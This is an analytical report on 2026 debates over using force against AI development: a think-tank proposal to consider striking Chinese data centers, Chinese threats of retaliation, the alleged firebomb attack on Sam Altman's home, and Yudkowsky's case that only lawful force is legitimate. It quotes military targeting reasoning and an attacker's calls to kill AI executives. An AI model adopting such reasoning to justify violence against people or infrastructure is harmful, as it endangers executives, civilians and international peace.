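In a passage quoted by the French technology site Developpez, Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) also quotes him as writing that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that bombing would cross a major threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. He was more hopeful about cyberattacks, which he thought "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

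At the event on September 3, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This went a little further than recommending an exercise. He compared the approach to the early nuclear age, when policymakers learned how the weapons worked and then reasoned toward a policy.

There is a reasonable case for his proposal. Armed forces routinely plan for wars that nobody wants, and an exercise might persuade officials that bombing China would be a terrible idea. A president who first considered the question during a crisis would probably make a worse decision. RAND's exercises on an AGI crisis had a similar purpose and attracted no comparable outrage, though the players were not asked to plan an attack on China.

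The intelligence Stokes asked for may not exist. He writes that AGI might emerge gradually or in a way that nobody can observe. He also imagines that China, which trails the United States by some months in frontier models, might catch up through a surprise breakthrough, perhaps in robotics. If American agencies had missed the breakthrough coming, they would be poorly placed to tell the president which buildings to bomb. Waiting for proof would not help much, because by then China could have copied the finished model to other sites. This is presumably why the options include preventive strikes, but those would have to rest on the weakest evidence.

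### From an exercise to a headline

Headlines dropped most of these distinctions. In its headline, The Star fairly described Stokes as urging the United States to "consider" strikes. The headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) turned this into an instruction and attributed it to him. Wilkins opened by joking that Stokes wanted to bomb China's data centers "to smithereens", and later presented the written sentence about crossing a threshold and the spoken remark about nuclear weapons as one passage. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classed the proposal as an AI hazard. Software wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

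One forum user made the opposite mistake, concluding that the press had invented the quotations to sow division because he searched CNAS's web page and didn't find them. The page carries only the summary and introduction, and Wilkins attributes the quotations to the full report.

Wilkins also read the "laggard state" in Stokes's passage on sabotage as the United States. The words he quotes, about a laggard sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems", could also describe China, and currently fit it better because China is behind. An American who accepts that falling behind can justify sabotage therefore gives China a reason to attack data centers in the United States.

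William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a nonprofit watchdog in Washington, objected most clearly. He told the South China Morning Post that strikes would risk "a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers" and that bombing data centers because of how China "might or might not" later use them would be "the height of recklessness". His second point is the stronger one against preventive strikes in particular, since Stokes had already acknowledged the risk of war. It also matches the law of armed conflict, under which a possible future military use does not make a civilian building a target.

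### The reaction in China

Guancha, a commercial news site, published *"Extremely Reckless": US Think Tank Proposes Attacking Chinese Data Centers* (2026) on September 4. The fullest text of this reaction is Chinese Press's *"Extremely Reckless": US Think Tank Proposes "Military Strikes" on Chinese Data Centers* (2026), on a Chinese-language site in Canada. The article accuses Stokes of using a technology that does not exist yet as an excuse to attack civilian infrastructure. It concedes that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but argues that openly discussing such an attack poisons the atmosphere. It then restates Beijing's position that humans must keep control of military AI and that countries should not weaponize technology or divide into blocs over it.

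Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Research Institute, rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons. In Kankan News's *AI Expert: Reckless Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centers Shows the US Is Anxious* (2026), he argued that a nuclear weapon is only a weapon, whereas AGI will be a foundation for almost every future technology, much as the internet is today. He thought Americans were treating AGI like a bomb because they were growing impatient in the race with China. Advocates of a halt would reply that a technology can be useful and still kill everyone. But judging by Peng's answer, it would be hard to persuade a government that sees data centers as the basis of its future economy.

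Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Communist Party-owned tabloid Global Times with a large online following, went much further. In *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centers, China Should Hit Targets on American Soil*, Hu (2026) wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and first hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific. Those data centers would be in third countries, as Amazon's were when Iran attacked them in the Gulf.

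Hu thought this would not be enough. If the United States struck the Chinese mainland, he wanted China to strike the American mainland with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. He said this would cost a few hundred million yuan (tens of millions of dollars), which China could easily afford. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible. The Pentagon expects it to pass that number by 2030, and Hu hoped it would do so sooner.

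China may well be able to carry out the conventional part of this threat. Erickson (2026), in *Quoted in Washington Times Article*, found new Chinese missile threats to the American homeland in the Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military. In a war that the United States had started by bombing China, Americans watching a missile approach could not tell whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear. They would have about half an hour to decide whether a nuclear attack had begun.

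None of these people spoke for a government. Hu described himself as a retired journalist giving a private opinion, and wrote that neither country's officials discuss such extreme confrontations in public. He is also known for provocative statements, so his article is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. It is better evidence of how a nationalist audience in China hears the threat, and leaders would have to consider that audience when responding to a strike.

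Hu also said he would not dismiss Stokes as one man with a wild idea, because American experts move between think tanks and government and Stokes might return to office. Kurt Campbell, one of CNAS's founders, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. Americans could likewise take Hu seriously because his old newspaper belongs to the ruling party. Each side has some reason to treat the other's unofficial hawks as a guide to policy, even when officials say nothing.

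### Threats and talks in the same month

The uproar over the report evidently did not prevent the US-China talks on AI later in September, or the two presidents' agreement on a channel for AI incidents. Stokes had expressed modest hopes for the talks, saying at the event that the best outcome would be for both sides to find them "constructive".

The Taiwanese outlet i-Media's *US Think Tank Lists "Bombing China's AI Data Centers" as an Option* (2026) found it contradictory for Americans to discuss military intervention while their government was setting up a dialogue on safety. Stokes would disagree, since he argues that rivalry and the need to coordinate will remain in tension and that policymakers should manage the tension instead of choosing one side. The United States and the Soviet Union combined the two in 1963, when they set up a hotline while aiming nuclear weapons at each other.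 But the hotline was for avoiding a war that neither government wanted. Frank talks about progress toward AGI would be harder to hold if China thought its answers might help the Pentagon choose targets.

### Stopping a rival or stopping everyone

A December 2025 CNAS commentary described opinions on AGI as ranging from building it through a "Manhattan Project" to using military preemption so that "no one" could. The strikes discussed in *Superpowers and AGI* would keep China from getting AGI first but leave the United States free to build it, so they fit neither description.

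Stokes treats loss of control of AI as only one of five ways AGI could shift the balance of power, along with economic growth, influence over information, new weapons and political upheaval. His recommendation on theft shows most clearly how his approach differs from a halt. If American spies stole a Chinese AGI, the United States would no longer be behind and would have less reason to bomb anything. An advocate of a halt would think the theft made matters worse, because two governments would then have the dangerous system.

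The expected-loss test, which weighs the deaths a strike might prevent against those it might cause, also gives different results for the two aims. In the earlier example, a strike with an even chance of working caused 480 million expected deaths through the risk of nuclear war. To justify it, losing the race to AGI would have to be as bad as 960 million deaths. A war with China might kill fewer people than one with Russia, which has many more warheads, but even if it killed only a third as many, losing the race would have to be as bad as 320 million deaths. Someone who expects superintelligence to cause extinction can point to a loss on that scale, but it is much harder to find one in a report whose author doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance.

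The two threats also differ in what China could do to avoid a strike. Under MIRI's plan, it could accept the same limits and inspections as the United States. If the strike were meant to preserve an American lead, China would have to stay behind for as long as Washington wanted. Few great powers would accept that without a fight, and China would have a strong reason to conceal its progress.

Hu thought the motive behind the report was American hegemony. In this case he was close to the truth, since the stated purpose was to stop China from getting AGI first. A coalition enforcing a halt would want to convince China that its purpose was different, and could do so only if the United States had visibly stopped its own AI training. Even then, Chinese leaders might remember that Americans had discussed bombing the same data centers to win the race to AGI.

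A better motive would also address only part of Hu's argument. Hu justified hitting the American mainland by arguing that an attack on Chinese soil makes American soil a fair target, and that reasoning applies whatever the attackers' motives. If China refused to join a halt and the United States bombed its data centers to save humanity, Hu could publish the same list of targets.

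## The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and what talk of force did to the case for a halt

Four months before Stokes and Hu's exchange about what governments might do to each other, a private individual allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, out of fear that AI would wipe out humanity. Some critics blamed the people who warn of extinction. Yudkowsky answered with a long essay arguing that a treaty enforced by air strikes has nothing in common with a firebomb. The attack also revived a debate among his allies, begun in 2023, over whether the air strike line in TIME had hurt their cause.

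### The attack and the court case

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement and the fullest official account, alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Sam Altman owns in San Francisco. The top of a driveway gate caught fire, but nobody was injured. At about 5 a.m., according to the complaint, Moreno-Gama hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene.

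He was also carrying a document in three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill he "must lead by example". This part also listed names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

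Moreno-Gama's online posts had become more urgent. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and described AI development as "a race to the grave". CNN reported that he had talked to the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare.

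His lawyers say he was in an acute mental health crisis. He had sought treatment for problems including psychosis and had been seeing a psychiatrist since February, according to Courthouse News. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Psychosis and fear of extinction could both have contributed to the attack, and a court may have to decide how much each did.

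The prediction of extinction was clearly on the defendant's mind. But neither the complaint nor the federal prosecutors' press release quotes him on air strikes, treaties or Yudkowsky, or suggests that he was thinking about the proposal to bomb data centers.

San Francisco prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with trying to murder Altman and a security guard, according to *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026). Barr also reported that gunfire hit Altman's home a few days later, when Moreno-Gama was already in custody. In May, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which carry 19 years to life, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. He also faces two federal charges, with maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years. The US attorney said the government would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence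 showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

In June, police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might be an accomplice (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said the defense was not seeking diversion for now, and the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

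### What the activist groups said

Moreno-Gama had posted on the forums of two groups, PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in May 2023 and took its name from the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Stop AI's two founders belonged to PauseAI until Holly Elmore, who runs its separate American organization, expelled them for wanting to break the law in their protests.

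Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group does with anyone it bans, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him yes, and he stopped posting.

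In November 2025, five months before the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers reported that one of Stop AI's founders had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Goldman writes that he had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces a Stop AI statement from the time, which says the group had alerted security at the major AI companies but knew of no specific threat.

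PauseAI argued that peaceful campaigns make violence less likely, because frightened people who have no movement to join may act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the same point to Goldman. They may be right in general, but this case gives them little support, because Moreno-Gama found both groups, learned that neither would tolerate violence, and allegedly carried out the attack anyway.

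### Whether warnings of extinction incite violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that if Yudkowsky and others constantly predict humanity's end, nobody should be surprised when a follower does something extreme. She thinks apocalyptic language can radicalize young and anxious followers even without a call for violence, and that the people who use it should answer for the results. She does not accuse campaigners of calling for violence, and said outright that Elmore never does.

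The title of the document's second part makes it hard to deny that fear of extinction played some role. But a true warning could affect a disturbed person in the same way as a false one, so the attack is no evidence about whether the warning is right. The charge also applies to people Weiss-Blatt did not name, including Altman. In May 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and eWeek reported that he still called the fear of AI justified after the attack.

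Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He told Goldman that ignoring the first group can feed resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups.

Yudkowsky accepts that a movement's leaders must ask their followers to behave, but he thinks that is roughly all anyone can ask of those leaders. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he writes that nobody should hold speech on important matters "hostage to the whim of any madman". He adds that current AI is already dangerous enough to need critics, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. This is a persuasive case against asking critics to stay silent, but it doesn't excuse every way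 of speaking. A campaigner can describe the danger without presenting a few named executives as the cause of everyone's death.

### The argument for lawful force

Yudkowsky begins the essay by conceding that a ban on superintelligence would rest on force. He quotes the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, and agrees that the same is true of a ban. He then distinguishes two kinds of force by how people experience them. In a well-run country, the state's violence comes from a few known sources and follows rules that even a fairly dull person can learn, so someone who pays his taxes knows he won't be shot. Nobody can learn such rules for avoiding violence from a stranger with a firebomb.

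He wants the ban to add one rule to that list, against building superintelligence. Altman would still have to fear only his country, state, county and city, and could avoid their force by obeying.

The second part of the argument is that violence by individuals could not stop AI even if the attacker had no morals. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google's founders shut down its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy its share of the chips, since Nvidia sells everything it can make. No single researcher is essential either, since someone else would make the same discovery a few months later.

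Yudkowsky contrasts stopping AI research with blocking coal plants. Someone who blocks one coal plant keeps some carbon out of the air, so even a small effort does some good. But stopping 5% of AI research, he argues, would only slightly delay everyone's death, and the attack would make the movement lose the public and political sympathy it needs to get a treaty. He notes that some supporters of rapid AI development had been taunting worried people for not turning violent, and tells young readers to draw the obvious conclusion about whom violence helps.

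His third complaint is that opponents falsely attribute the phrases "bombing datacenters" and "nuking datacenters" to him to make a state enforcing a ban sound like "some guy with a truck bomb". He thinks the wording of the TIME article, even out of context, shows that he meant action by states.

The replaceability argument is sound as far as it goes, but it also applies to air strikes. Bombing one data center while the others keep running achieves as little as attacking one executive. Yudkowsky seems to recognize this, because he now describes the strike as protecting "a previously successful ban". In TIME he had suggested the United States might start alone, but by his own reasoning a strike at that stage would have accomplished almost nothing.

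The argument from predictability is weaker between countries than within one. Governments have no common police force, and Article XII of MIRI's draft lets each member judge whether the evidence justifies an attack. A country that never joined would face a rule it had no part in making, and a strike on it would probably be illegal without the Security Council's approval. In that case, the force Yudkowsky calls lawful would be an announced policy of powerful states. The policy could still be predictable. Many people expect more than that of a law, but his definition requires nothing more, since he says that even a very unjust law differs from banditry if people can avoid its penalties.

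### Objections from the essay's readers

Several people who replied to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but doubted that states are always the predictable party. One cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules the king was breaking. A reader in Russia said the distinction had first struck him as unintuitive because he lives under laws so broad that everyone has broken some of them, and nobody can avoid the state's violence by obeying. He wondered how a ban would work there, then supposed that convincing Putin that AI threatened him personally might be enough.

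Others thought Yudkowsky had gone too far in dismissing small efforts. One, defending lawful efforts, wrote that if Google closed its laboratory while it was ahead, the world might gain months to pass laws or make AI safer, and that several local restrictions could add up to pressure for a global one. Someone else replied that local efforts can help or hinder a wider coalition, and that political violence hinders it. This is a better argument against violence than replaceability, because it holds even if an attack would buy time.

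One reader thought Yudkowsky's comparison of the attack to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer would not reach the people who most needed to hear it. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas an attacker presumably believes that Altman is helping to drive the AI race. The reader suggested comparing the attack to murdering smokers to prevent cancer, because smoking does cause cancer but murdering smokers still would not prevent it.

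Another objection was that Yudkowsky's essay spends thousands of words on why terrorism would fail and very few on why it is wrong. One reader said that this is what unsettles ordinary people, who suspect that someone with such an elaborate argument against killing might one day find one for it. Yudkowsky chose this emphasis deliberately, writing that good people might accept a moral answer but others would not, and that he wanted an answer that would work on everybody.

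Arguing from results invites readers to look for exceptions, and these readers suggested the American Revolution and the Weathermen, a militant group that bombed government buildings in the 1970s. Some of the Weathermen later became professors, but as another reader pointed out, that shows only that those members did well, not that their cause did.

Yudkowsky is right that he never wrote either phrase and has never proposed nuclear strikes as policy. But after he complained of being misquoted, a reader found an old interview in which he had imagined a future where the United States and China had signed a treaty to use nuclear weapons to enforce a worldwide ban. Yudkowsky replied that he did not remember saying this. He wrote that he had been speaking off the cuff and imagining a world that had somehow survived, not recommending a policy. He retracted the example and apologized for it, but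 still considered "nuking datacenters" a straw man. Opponents who got the idea from that interview were careless with it, but they had some basis for it.

### Did the air strike line hurt the case for a halt?

It is easy to argue that talk of force hurt the case for a halt. It gave journalists a headline and opponents a slogan. After the attack on Altman's home, which had no visible connection to air strikes, Yudkowsky still felt he had to spend part of an essay explaining what he had said about them three years earlier. People who might have supported a treaty may have first heard of it as a plan to bomb China. Campaigners who never mentioned force have had to distance themselves from it, and PauseAI's American branch vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages to avoid any association with extreme views.

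Some defenders of the line say it attracted attention and made a pause or ordinary regulation look moderate by comparison. Others, including Yudkowsky, argue that it was necessary whatever its effect on opinion. He writes that a treaty nobody will enforce is not a real treaty, and that if he had left enforcement out, critics would have said he was too naive to realize that enforcement might take force.

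The prediction that everyone would die seems to have drawn most of the attention in 2023. Peter Doocy quoted it at the White House and left the air strikes out of his question. The first large protest group took its name from the milder letter. An article with the same prediction and no air strikes might have drawn nearly as much attention, though it would have been a less honest account of what its author wanted.

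### What research on radical movements suggests

Sociologists call the effect of a movement's extremists on its moderates the "radical flank effect." In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants who read about a moderate group supported it more, and saw it as more reasonable, if they also read about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

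Yudkowsky broke no laws and blocked no roads, so only his agenda was radical. Judging by that last result, a radical agenda alone does little for moderates. And because a halt was itself the radical position, any benefit would have gone to people asking for less, such as a short pause or safety testing.

A field study offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's ring road for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the disruption, so something else may have caused part of the change.

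Extreme tactics tend to reduce support for the movements that use them. In six experiments that Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published in 2020, people supported a movement less when its protesters blocked highways or vandalized property. In five of the six, they also became less favorable to the movement's cause.

The evidence on violence is less decisive than Yudkowsky implies in his essay. He writes that statistics show nonviolent movements succeed more often, but he doesn't name a source. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. Those campaigns were trying to topple governments or expel occupiers, goals very different from regulating an industry.

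One of the essay's readers, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 90% confident that peaceful protest works and 80% confident that violent protest doesn't, but gave only a 40% chance that violence backfires. He was cautious about backfiring because of the experiments he relied on. In a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, reading about a peaceful protest raised support for its cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, while reading about a violent one lowered it by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Another reader objected that few researchers would want to publish a finding that violence works, so the published research may be biased against that conclusion. The reviewer also knew of no good direct evidence on the case most like the AI movement, where nearly everyone is peaceful and one or two people are not.

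All these studies are about what protesters do. Asking governments to enforce a treaty with bombs is different, so the results apply only loosely to the line about air strikes.

### Polls, politicians and the problem of cause

PauseAI says that most people already want a pause in advanced AI development, and U.S. polls broadly support this claim. In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter and the TIME article, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults supported a pause and 25% opposed one. That September, 63% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, said that rules should aim to prevent superintelligence. In an October 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 adults, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until developers could show it was safe, or none ever.

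The last two figures are almost the same, but the questions differ too much to show whether opinion had changed, and advocacy groups commissioned both polls. None of the three questions covered what should happen to a country that refused. Someone can want superintelligence banned without being willing to risk a war over it, so these majorities are not evidence of support for air strikes.

Growth in support is easier to see among politicians. In 2023 people in the White House press room laughed at the prediction of extinction, and by September 2026 a senator and a representative had proposed a federal ban on superintelligence. It is unclear from this growth what effect the rhetoric had. AI improved enormously over the same three years, and people began to worry about their jobs, their electricity bills and their children's chatbots. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began warning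 the public. Any of these could have led members of Congress to propose a ban even if Yudkowsky had never mentioned an air strike, and support might have grown faster or slower without that line.

A survey experiment could provide better evidence than the trend does. Researchers could give half their respondents a case for a worldwide ban that ends with sanctions, and the other half the same case with the air strike added, then ask both groups whether they support the ban. This would measure how people first react to the mention of an air strike, but not the effect of three years of jokes and headlines about it.

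The line has evidently not stopped people from consulting Yudkowsky. He writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that people proposing a national ban on new data centers asked for his opinion. He told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data center abroad, and they later added a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect.

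Sanders and Casar also want their ban to extend to other countries, but the summary of their bill does not mention military force. They would have had good reason to omit it whether the TIME article had made their proposal easier to put forward or they had only learned from it what not to say.
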